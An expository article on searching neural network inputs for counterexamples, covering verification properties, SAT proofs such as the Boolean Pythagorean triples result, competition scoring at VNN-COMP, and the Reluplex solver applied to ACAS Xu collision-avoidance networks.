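# Searching the Inputs of a Neural Network: Solvers, Optimisers and Evolutionary Methods, and What They Can Verify

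## What it means to search a network's inputs

Neural network verification is the part of computer science that tries to prove statements about everything a trained neural network can do. A neural network is a function that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into output numbers, such as a score for each possible label. Engineers usually judge a network by running it on a large collection of examples and counting the mistakes. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) explain in their survey of the field, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, that this is not enough because the set of possible inputs is effectively infinite. Nobody can check them one by one, and a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on a new input or on one that an attacker has chosen to make it fail.

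Other fields also have enormous search spaces and have built programs to search them: solvers that reason about logical and arithmetic constraints, optimisers that follow slopes, and evolutionary programs that create better candidates from good ones. Researchers have used all three to search the inputs of neural networks. A failure found this way is easy to interpret, but the meaning of a search that finds none depends on how the method searched.

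### Properties and counterexamples

A search needs an exact statement of what counts as a failure. Albarghouthi (2021) observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that no one can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. People therefore can't specify full correctness for such a task, but they can specify narrower requirements, called *properties*. A property consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. It holds if the network's output f(x) is in Y for every x in X. For a robot's controller, X might be all situations with an obstacle on the right, and Y all outputs other than "move right".

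The most studied property is *local robustness*. For an image that the network labels correctly, X is the set of images in which every pixel is within a small distance ε of its original value. Y is the set of outputs in which the original label still has the highest score.

A *counterexample* is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. In a small example from Albarghouthi, the function adds 1 to its input, X is all numbers up to 0.1, and the output must be at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so the property is false. But every input of zero or less passes, so a tester who tried a million negative numbers would find no counterexample.

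Verification therefore means determining whether X contains a counterexample. The user gives a solver a formula that describes one (the input is in X, the network computes its output, and the output is outside Y), and the solver checks whether any values make the formula true. It returns "satisfiable" if some do, in which case the property fails, and "unsatisfiable" if none do, in which case the property holds.

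A proof establishes only the specific property being verified. Proving that a network is robust around one photograph of a dog doesn't show that it is robust around another. Somebody has to choose which properties are worth proving, and Albarghouthi, like some others, thinks this choice is harder than the verification.

### What a failed search proves

A single counterexample refutes a property, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input, however the input was found. Proving that no counterexample exists is much harder. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* that many methods can find failures in networks but cannot guarantee that there are none. A search that finds no counterexample may have missed one. It proves the property only if the method has accounted for every part of X, either by examining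 it or by showing that it contains no counterexample.

Some networks have few enough inputs that a computer can check every point on a fine grid. The ACAS Xu networks, which are small and issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions, take five numbers as input. At 100 steps for each number there are 100^5 = 10^10 combinations, which a computer that evaluates a billion inputs a second would check in ten seconds. This would not prove how the network behaves on every input, because the inputs vary continuously and the grid leaves gaps between its points.

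This approach is impractical for images. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with 256 possible grey levels, so there are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible pictures. The same computer, running since the Big Bang, would have checked fewer than 10^27 of them.

Most of those pictures are meaningless noise, so a search can be restricted to the neighbourhood of a real image, but even that contains a very large number of images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verification programs, describes robustness tasks on small colour photographs with a radius of 2/255. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Each value may move by at most two levels up or down,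 less than one per cent of the full range, which leaves five choices per value. That makes 5^3072, or about 10^2147, images, which is more than the entire space of MNIST digits. The true count is a little lower if some values are already near pure black or full brightness.

Random sampling cannot rule out failures either. If a million randomly drawn digit images all pass, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about three images in a million fail. With 10^1888 possible images, more than 10^1882 could still fail, and an attacker has no reason to choose images at random.

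### Why size alone does not settle the difficulty

These numbers apply only to a search that tries inputs one at a time. Suppose a network's output is just a weighted sum of the 784 pixels plus a constant. A search can find the highest output over all 10^1888 images by making each pixel white if its weight is positive and black if it is negative, which takes 784 comparisons. If that output meets the condition, the search has ruled out every image as a counterexample after evaluating only one.

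Real networks are more complicated but are built from the same parts. An input passes through a series of *layers*. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds constants (the biases), and applies an activation function to each result. Training adjusts the weights and biases. Most verification work assumes that the activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, x), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero.

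For any given input, each ReLU is either on or off. The *activation pattern* records which are on and which are off, and n ReLUs allow at most 2^n patterns. When the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to weighted sums like the one above. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that the inputs sharing a pattern always form a convex region, one without dents or holes. If X and the output condition are also linear, a computer can quickly search one region for a counterexample.

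A network with two ReLUs shows how this works. The first receives x, the second receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. Let X be all numbers from −1 to 1, and let the property be that the output never exceeds 1. Each ReLU can be on or off, which gives four patterns. The ReLUs can't both be on, since x would have to be positive and negative at once, and they are both off only at x = 0, where the output is 0. In the other two patterns the output is x or −x, neither of which exceeds 1 on X, so checking four patterns proves the property for all the infinitely many inputs in X.

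Cruder reasoning can take even less computation. Each ReLU here outputs something between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This proves that the output never exceeds 3. It cannot prove that the output never exceeds 1, because the estimate allows both ReLUs to reach 1 together, which no input achieves. If we split X at zero and repeat the estimate on each half, one ReLU is always 0 in each half, so the bound falls to 1 and the property is proved. In the general procedure that Strong and colleagues describe, the search stops if it finds a violation, moves on from any region it can prove safe, and splits a region further when it can do neither.

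An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible patterns, but most of them never occur. For a single hidden layer of m ReLUs and n inputs in general position, a classical formula gives the exact number of regions: the sum of the binomial coefficients "m choose i" for i from 0 to n. This is roughly m^n/n! when m is much larger than n, and about 2 × 10^10 for 300 ReLUs and five inputs. For deeper networks with random weights, Hanin and Rolnick prove an upper bound of similar form, up to a constant, on the average number of regions per unit of volume. They also counted regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks learning MNIST. The count started near half the square of the number of ReLUs and changed little during training. For 60 ReLUs, that is about 1,800 regions, compared with a theoretical maximum of about 10^18 patterns.

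This result is encouraging for networks with few inputs, but much less so for image classifiers. For one layer of 1,750 ReLUs and 784 inputs, the formula still gives about 5 × 10^521 regions, against an upper limit of about 6 × 10^526. The result also describes typical networks, and weights chosen for the purpose can produce vastly more regions than the average. The small size of X makes verification somewhat easier, because if a ReLU stays on, or stays off, for every input in X, the verifier can treat it as linear instead of considering both cases.

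### NP-completeness

A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a counterexample is in NP, because checking a candidate takes one run of the network. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The classic example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true.

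Strong and colleagues report that neural network verification is also NP-complete, and the proof turns logical formulas into networks. No known method is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists. Albarghouthi attributes the difficulty to the ReLUs, each of which either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Without those choices, the problem could be solved in polynomial time, however many pixels the image had.

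NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to search. A formula with n variables has 2^n assignments, and the basic algorithm behind modern SAT solvers sometimes has to go through all of them. In easier cases, it finds that one part of the formula forces a variable to be true, which rules out half of the remaining assignments, and that this forces another variable in turn. No one can tell from a problem's size alone how long the search will take.

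If a counterexample exists, the counterexample itself is short evidence of that, but if none exists, no one knows how to guarantee comparably short evidence.

### Sound and complete

A verifier can report that a property holds, that it is violated, or that the answer is unknown. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports that a violated property holds. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a real counterexample. Definitions of completeness vary slightly. Liu and colleagues require a complete solver never to answer "unknown" and never to report a false violation, while Strong and colleagues mention only the requirement about false violations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats soundness and completeness as the most important way to classify verifiers for safety.

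A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound but useless. The crude estimate for the two-ReLU network was sound and useful, but incomplete, because with the limit at 1 it could neither prove the property nor produce a counterexample. Splitting into cases until every ReLU is fixed makes the method complete, but a network with n ReLUs can require up to 2^n cases. In practice, users set a time limit, and a complete verifier that runs out of time gives them no more information than an incomplete one.

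If a verifier can't be both sound and complete, it should be sound, because an incomplete verifier sometimes fails to give an answer, while an unsound one can certify a dangerous network as safe. Some developers openly give up soundness instead. SobolBox, a 2026 competition entry, samples inputs and then optimises from the best ones. It can answer "unsat" when its search has found no violation, and its developer describes those answers as high-confidence but unsound.

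### Three families of search

*Solvers* treat the network and the property as a system of constraints and analyse whole regions of inputs at once. They include SAT solvers, their extensions to arithmetic, and methods that split the problem and bound each part. Only this family can prove that the input being searched for does not exist.

*Gradient-based optimisers* start from an input and compute the direction in which a small change moves the output fastest towards a violation. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step to the edge of the allowed set. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and pulls the input back into the set after each one. These methods scale to large networks far better than solvers, but they check only the inputs they reach along the way.

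*Evolutionary methods* keep a population of candidate inputs, score them, discard the worst and make variations on the rest. They need only the network's outputs, so they work where gradients are unavailable. If they fail to find a suitable input, they too give no proof that none exists.

Many tools combine families. One of the competition's organisers entered SuperSimple in 2026 as a deliberately minimal baseline. It first runs PGD to look for a quick counterexample, then tries to prove the property by bounding the outputs, and returns "unknown" if both fail.

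### How the competition keeps score

VNN-COMP, a contest held every year since 2020, is the main place where verifiers are compared on equal terms. In 2026 its regular track had 24 benchmarks with a total of 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a timeout. The timeouts in a benchmark can normally add up to no more than six hours. The 186 ACAS Xu instances got 116 seconds each, although some had originally taken days or never finished.

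A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is "holds" or "violated". A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout, crash or "unknown" scores zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which keeps the large benchmarks from outweighing the small ones.

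The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on that input themselves. In 2026 a bug in one entrant, Agate, spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out. This contributed to 955 incorrect results, and Agate finished with a score of zero.

Rounding in computer arithmetic makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier editions of the competition accepted inputs that lay very slightly outside the permitted set. Ladner and colleagues explain that widening the set changes the question, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the widened one. Since 2026 the input must lie within the permitted set, with no tolerance. If the recomputed output falls short of violating the property by no more than 10^-4, the tool keeps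 its points, but its answer cannot count against a rival that reported "holds".

These rules catch false alarms reliably but false proofs only sometimes. A tool that wrongly reports "holds" loses points only if another tool produces a counterexample; otherwise the answer counts as correct. The organisers have added some benchmarks whose proposers know the answers beforehand. In the longer term, they would like to require tools to provide a checkable proof with every "unsatisfiable" result.

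## The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem: a SAT solver excludes 10^2355 cases

Modern SAT solvers can supply a checkable proof when they answer "unsatisfiable". One of the best-known examples concerns Pythagorean triples, which are positive whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer to whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. More than twenty years later, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) answered the question in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825, so none exists for all the positive whole numbers.

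A computer can check the colouring up to 7,824 in a second. Proving the theorem, however, means showing that all 2^7825, or about 10^2355, colourings of the numbers up to 7,825 fail. The previous record colouring reached 7,664, and nobody knew whether there was a limit.

### The formula

The formula has one true/false variable for each number: x3 is true if 3 is red and false if 3 is blue. Each triple adds two *clauses*, which are lists of conditions joined by "or". For 3, 4 and 5 they are:

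- x3 or x4 or x5
- not x3 or not x4 or not x5

The first clause rules out colouring all three numbers blue, and the second rules out colouring them all red. The other six colourings of 3, 4 and 5 remain possible. A solution of the whole formula must satisfy every clause.

Only 6,494 of the numbers up to 7,825 belong to a triple in that range. These numbers form 9,472 triples, which give 18,944 clauses, just 14 more than for 7,824. The program that generates the clauses is 19 lines long, so a person can check it by reading it.

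Heule and his co-authors then simplified the formula. If a number belongs to only one triple, it can always take whichever colour keeps that triple mixed, so they removed the triple. Each removal may leave another number in only one triple, and repeating the step reduced the formula to 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. Swapping red and blue turns one valid colouring into another, so they could also assume that 2,520, the number in the most triples, is red. This halved the search.

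### How the solver searches

Most modern SAT solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure because the solvers applied to networks often build on it. The solver first makes a *decision* by picking a variable and giving it a value. It then performs *unit propagation*. If all but one of the conditions in a clause are false, the last one must be true, so the solver sets its variable accordingly. This may force the values of variables in other clauses.

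Take the triples (9, 12, 15), (12, 16, 20) and (15, 20, 25). Suppose the solver has made 9 red, 16 blue and 25 blue, followed by forty decisions about unrelated numbers, and now makes 20 blue. Since 16 and 20 are both blue, 12 must be red. Since 20 and 25 are both blue, 15 must be red. Now 9, 12 and 15 are all red, which is a *conflict*.

A simpler search would reverse its last decision and carry on, and could then run into the same conflict again for every other way of colouring the forty unrelated numbers. A CDCL solver instead traces the conflict back to 9 being red and 16, 20 and 25 being blue. It then adds a *learned clause* that forbids this combination by requiring that 9 be blue or at least one of 16, 20 and 25 be red.

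This clause excludes a sixteenth of all the colourings, or more than 10^2354. The original clauses already ruled them all out, but without the new clause the solver would have had to derive that repeatedly.

The solver discards the forty unrelated decisions and *backjumps* to the point where it had just made 25 blue. There the learned clause immediately forces 20 to be red. From time to time the solver also *restarts*, dropping all its decisions but keeping clauses it has learned, so that a poor early decision doesn't trap it for long.

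The formula is satisfiable if the solver assigns every variable a value without a conflict, and unsatisfiable if a conflict occurs that doesn't depend on any decision.

### Turning the search into a proof

Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, gives a formula small enough to follow to the end. (Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs, and LRAT is a file format for proofs from SAT solvers.) With the variables renamed a, b and c, its clauses are:

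1. a or b or c
2. a or b or not c
3. a or not b
4. not a or b
5. not a or not b or c
6. not a or not b or not c

Suppose the solver first makes a false. Clause 3 then forces b to be false, after which clause 1 requires c to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false. Making a false was the only decision that led to this conflict, so the solver learns the clause "a", which rules out four of the eight assignments. Now a has to be true, clause 4 makes b true, and clauses 5 and 6 require opposite values of c. No decision is left to undo, so the solver has proved the formula unsatisfiable after a single decision.

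The learned clauses can serve as a proof. Clauses 1 and 2 together imply "a or b", and adding clause 3 gives "a". Clauses 5 and 6 imply "not a or not b", and adding clause 4 gives "not a". Combining "a" with "not a" leaves the *empty clause*, which has no conditions and so can never be true. Each step is a *resolution*, which takes one clause containing a variable and another containing its negation, and joins everything else in the two. A separate program can check the steps without repeating the search, so nobody has to trust the solver.

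The Pythagorean proof uses a format called DRAT, which also allows some clauses that don't follow from the formula. One of them is the assumption that 2,520 is red, since the formula alone allows it to be blue. Adding such a clause is safe if it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, and the checker verifies this too.

### Cube-and-conquer

CDCL works well when a short refutation exists but struggles otherwise. Heule and colleagues therefore divided the problem until the pieces had short refutations. A *cube* is a combination of decisions, such as "3 is red and 5 is blue", and each cube defines a smaller problem. *Cube-and-conquer* uses one solver to choose the cubes and a CDCL solver to solve the smaller problems.

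The first solver chooses where to split by looking ahead. It tries both colours for a number, runs unit propagation and measures how much the formula simplifies. It then splits on a number for which both colours simplify the formula a lot. This produced a million cubes, each fixing between 12 and 49 decisions. The look-ahead solver split every cube again, and the CDCL solver worked through the pieces one by one, reusing what it had learned from one piece on the next.

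Splitting took the equivalent of 21,900 hours on one processor core, and solving took 13,200. The total is about four years of computing, which 800 cores completed in about two days. The authors first estimated 300,000 hours using the splitting program's default settings, then reduced this by tuning the settings by hand. On each of five randomly chosen cubes, cube-and-conquer was between about 1.1 and 6 times faster than CDCL alone.

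The cubes must also cover every possible colouring. When the researchers used the same million cubes for the numbers up to 7,824, only one cube contained valid colourings, and it contained a huge number of them. A search that skipped that cube would have concluded that 7,824 was impossible too. To check coverage, they used a solver to look for an assignment outside all the cubes and obtained a proof that none exists.

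### The 200-terabyte proof

The full proof has three parts, which show that simplifying the formula did not remove its last solution, that no cube contains a solution, and that the cubes together cover every case. The second part takes up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 after compression. The authors checked all of it but published only the cubes, which take up 68 gigabytes. Anyone could regenerate the proof from these in about 13,000 CPU hours and check it in another 16,000.

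Other researchers later verified the solution in Coq, another program for checking mathematical proofs. But Szeider reports that the link to the 68-gigabyte archive no longer worked in August 2026. Anyone without a copy would have to repeat the splitting as well.

Heule and his co-authors describe proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. They found a partial explanation for why 7,825 is the limit. If 2,520 is coloured red, 2,304 numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are always red, while 625 and 7,800 are always blue. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. This doesn't explain why those four colours are fixed, and the evidence that they are is again a computation. Nobody knows whether a proof exists that a person could read.

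SAT solvers can also help people find more conventional proofs. In *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs*, Przybocki (2026) describes using them to look for examples in graph theory. A dialogue with ChatGPT then led to a conjecture, language models wrote a proof, and another AI system translated it into more than 1,000 lines of Lean.

### Larger searches and better checks

*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) applies cube-and-conquer to the equation a + b = c. Five colours are enough to colour the numbers from 1 to 160 so that a, b and c never all share a colour, but not the numbers from 1 to 161. Given a suitable restriction, a solver can find a colouring up to 160 in less than a minute, whereas proving that none exists up to 161 took more than 14 CPU years. Any valid colouring has 120 versions that differ only in which colour is which, so Heule added clauses that fix the order of the colours. The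 proof exceeds two petabytes, and converting and checking it took another 36 CPU years. Heule thinks the sixth Schur number may be out of reach of any computational method.

Geometry problems are closer to neural networks because they involve continuous quantities. Heule and Scheucher (2024), in *Happy Ending*, proved that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside it. A set of 29 points without such a hexagon was already known. The coordinates can take infinitely many values, so the formula leaves them out. For each group of three points, sorted from left to right, it records only whether the third lies above or below the line through the first two. These 4,060 true/false facts play much the same role as the activation pattern of a ReLU network.

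The formula is also a relaxation. Every real set of points matches an assignment of these facts, but some assignments match no set of points. Showing that the formula is unsatisfiable therefore proves the theorem, but a satisfying assignment might not have been a real counterexample. The computation used 312,418 cubes and about 17,300 CPU hours. A checker read the 180 terabytes of proof as the solver wrote it, so nobody had to store it.

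A proof checker can confirm that a formula has no solution, but not that the formula correctly represents the original problem. In *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) point out that Heule and Scheucher had only sketched the argument linking their formula to the geometry, and had left several gaps. Subercaseaux's team completed the argument in Lean and then solved all 312,418 cubes again, which took 25,876.5 CPU hours on different hardware.

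Szeider's 2026 tool is meant to make such results easier to check and reuse by turning a solver's proof into a Lean theorem while the solver is still running. It checked 174 terabytes of proofs for the hexagon problem without a failure. Szeider does not claim the final theorem, however, because an early version of the tool recorded the checks in a way that prevents Lean from soundly combining them. For five other problems, Szeider completed every step from the mathematical statement to a Lean theorem. The largest of these theorems shows that any two-colouring of the numbers from 1 to 312 contains three evenly spaced numbers in the first colour or eighteen in the second. Szeider did not keep the proofs for that theorem, which totalled 25.9 terabytes.

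*Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) studies patterns of majority preference that no five voters can produce. Its authors check each proof, publish a short fingerprint of the file and then delete the file. A reader can use the fingerprint to confirm that a regenerated file is identical, but must run the solver again to check the proof.

A solution is still much easier to document than a proof that none exists. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) deals with a version of Schur's problem in which a and b must differ. The solver found a five-colouring of the numbers up to 207, which anyone can check from five lists. This colouring refutes a conjecture from the 1950s, mentioned by Heule, that 196 is the maximum, but it doesn't show that 208 is impossible. The search considered only colourings with a particular structure, so an "unsatisfiable" answer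 would have excluded only those.

### How much depends on the formula

These problems had short, precise statements, and the people who solved them knew how to exploit their structure. Heule and Scheucher first estimated that the hexagon problem would take about 1,000 CPU years with a straightforward formula and a standard splitting tool. A better formula and a split designed by hand reduced this to about two CPU years.

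The choice of split greatly affected the computing time. On a smaller geometric problem, the standard tool would have needed about 10,000 CPU hours, ten times the estimate for not splitting, while the best hand-made split needed 231 CPU hours. Standard tools sometimes work well, as in *From the Finite to the Infinite* (2025), which uses SAT solvers to improve bounds on a conjecture about colouring the edges of hypercubes.

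### A small formula with no short proof

A small formula can still be very hard for clause learning. One example is the problem of fitting ten pigeons into nine holes with no two sharing. The usual formula has 90 variables, one for each combination of pigeon and hole. Ten clauses put every pigeon in some hole, and 405 more keep each pair of pigeons out of the same hole. Counting is enough to see that this is impossible, but the proof that Szeider used in tests of the Lean tool takes up 63.4 megabytes.

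Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of even the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. Resolution has no direct way to count the pigeons, so it must work through a huge number of partial arrangements.

Haken's theorem applies to CDCL because a solver derives each learned clause by resolution. A run that ends in "unsatisfiable" therefore contains a resolution proof and cannot be much shorter than that proof. Better decisions or more restarts cannot remove this limit. Splitting into cubes cannot remove it either, because resolution also joins the cubes' separate proofs into one.

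*Extended resolution* allows a proof to introduce a new variable as an abbreviation, for instance for "a and b". Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that this gives the pigeonhole formulas proofs of polynomial length. The new variables describe a smaller version of the problem, in which the last pigeon and the last hole are removed and any other pigeon in that hole moves to the removed pigeon's old place. Ten pigeons in nine holes become nine in eight, and repeating the step leads to two pigeons in one hole. Symmetry can also help, because the pigeons are interchangeable, like the colours in Schur's problem.

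Heule and colleagues note that DRAT proofs are as powerful as extended resolution, up to a polynomial difference in length. DRAT can therefore express the short proof, but a solver still has to find useful abbreviations. Heule and Scheucher found an automatic method for this extremely slow on the hexagon problem, so they chose the new variables themselves. In a test on one cube, their variables cut the formula from 5.8 million clauses to 667,005 and the solving time from 136 seconds to 45.

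## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks: an SMT solver for ReLUs

The formulas for Pythagorean triples and pigeonholes contain only true/false variables. Neural networks also compute with real numbers, so a solver for networks has to combine logical choices with arithmetic. Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) then proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs from an early prototype of an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

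### What the networks do

All large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that helps prevent midair collisions. ACAS X is a newer system, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu uses measurements of a nearby aircraft, the *intruder*, to tell its own aircraft, the *ownship*, whether to turn. The developers computed this advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB. Certified avionics hardware might not have room for such a table, so they explored replacing it with neural networks that take up less than 3 MB.

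Seven quantities describe an encounter. The developers restricted two of them to a few values: the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds) and the previous advisory (five values). They trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading
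- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the speed of the ownship
- the speed of the intruder

The 300 ReLUs form six hidden layers. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", and the lowest score determines the advice. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn by 3 degrees.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for the networks.

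### Two of the ten properties

Katz and his co-authors wrote ten properties. The first says that if the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. In feet and feet per second:

- inputs: ρ ≥ 55,947.691, ownship speed ≥ 1,145, intruder speed ≤ 60
- output: score for "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500

The third property says that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. With angles in radians:

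- inputs: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, ownship speed ≥ 980, intruder speed ≥ 960
- output: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

In a counterexample to the third property, the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four scores, which gives four linear inequalities. The input conditions and the weighted sums inside the network are also linear, so the ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the problem.

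### Why general solvers get stuck

An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with a *theory solver*, which handles a theory such as linear arithmetic. Most SMT solvers follow a design called DPLL(T), where T stands for the theory. The SAT solver treats each inequality as a true/false variable and chooses which ones should hold. The theory solver then checks whether any real numbers satisfy those inequalities together. If none do, the SAT solver has to make a different choice.

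A ReLU is usually described to such a solver with an "or": either its input is at least 0 and its output equals its input, or its input is at most 0 and its output is 0. Theory solvers for linear arithmetic can handle long lists of conditions that must all hold, but the SAT solver has to choose one of the two cases, or *phases*, for each ReLU. With 300 ReLUs, it may face 2^300 combinations. It may also have to fix many phases before the arithmetic contradicts a combination that no input produces. Katz and his co-authors report that this explosion also happens in practice.

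### Simplex with ReLUs

Reluplex moves the ReLUs into the arithmetic part of the solver. Its name combines "ReLU" with "simplex", the standard method for solving linear constraints.

Simplex gives every variable a value, then repairs the values that are out of bounds. It can change some variables directly and calculates the others from them using the equations. If a calculated variable is out of bounds, simplex first performs a *pivot*, which picks a directly adjustable variable with room to move in the direction needed and rewrites the equations so that the two swap roles. It then performs an *update*, which sets the out-of-bounds variable to an allowed value and recalculates the variables that depend on it. The update may push another variable out of bounds, which simplex repairs next. If a variable is out of bounds and no adjustable variable can move in a direction that would correct it,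 the constraints have no solution.

Reluplex represents each ReLU with two variables, b for its input and f for its output. At first it requires only that f is not negative. Simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds, and Reluplex also lets them violate the rule f = max(0, b). Once the bounds hold, it picks a ReLU that violates the rule and changes b or f to satisfy it. It then repairs any bounds that this change violated.

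Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two ReLUs, whose equations match the example in the introduction. The first ReLU receives x, the second receives −x, and y is the sum of their outputs. (They describe y as always equal to x, but with these equations that is true only when x is not negative.) The solver has to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y lies between 0.5 and 1.

Reluplex adds a variable to each equation to measure how far it is from holding. All three of these must end at 0:

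- a1 = b1 − x
- a2 = b2 + x
- a3 = y − f1 − f2

The solver starts with every variable at 0 and proceeds as follows.

| Step | x | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | a1 | a2 | a3 | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a3 is not 0 |
| Pivot a3 with f1, reset a3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f1 is not max(0, b1) |
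| Raise b1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a1 is not 0 |
| Pivot a1 with x, reset a1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a2 is not 0 |
| Pivot a2 with b2, reset a2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

After the first pivot, the third equation is f1 = y − f2 − a3, so resetting a3 to 0 raises f1 to 0.5. All the linear constraints now hold, but the first ReLU outputs 0.5 from an input of 0. Raising b1 fixes the first ReLU but violates the first equation, so the next two pivots adjust x and then b2. The second ReLU now receives −0.5 and outputs 0, as it should. The solver has found the input 0.5 without guessing whether either ReLU is on or off.

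### Tightening bounds and splitting

Reluplex also uses the equations to narrow the range of each variable. In the example, x lies between 0 and 1, so b2 = −x is never positive and the second ReLU always outputs 0. The network's output therefore cannot exceed 1. If the query had required an output of at least 1.5, Reluplex could have proved from the bounds alone that no input satisfies it.

If x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the bounds allow y to reach 2, as the crude estimate in the introduction did. Reluplex can then split on the first ReLU, which also determines whether the second is active and limits y to 1 in both cases.

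Each split can double the work, so Reluplex delays splitting. In the experiments, it split on a ReLU only after five attempts to repair it. After splits on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds often fixed every other ReLU as active or inactive. When the bounds contradict each other, Reluplex can backjump over several splits at once, as a CDCL solver does.

Katz and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but a large network can require millions of pivots, so their program used ordinary floating-point numbers, which are much faster. It measured the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the equations if the error exceeded 10^-6. They acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the answers but do not guarantee them.

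### The 2017 experiments

Katz and his co-authors first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks. Each query was whether a particular output could reach a given value, and in all eight it could. The time limit was four hours. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of the queries. Yices solved two, in 1 and 37 seconds, and MathSAT also solved two, in 34 minutes and 2.7 hours. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in a second each and timed out on every query that required it to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under 10 seconds and the other in 93. Because every query had a solution, the comparison did not test how well the solvers prove that no solution exists.

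The ten properties were a harder test. They produced 171 combinations of a network and a property.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
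| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
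| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

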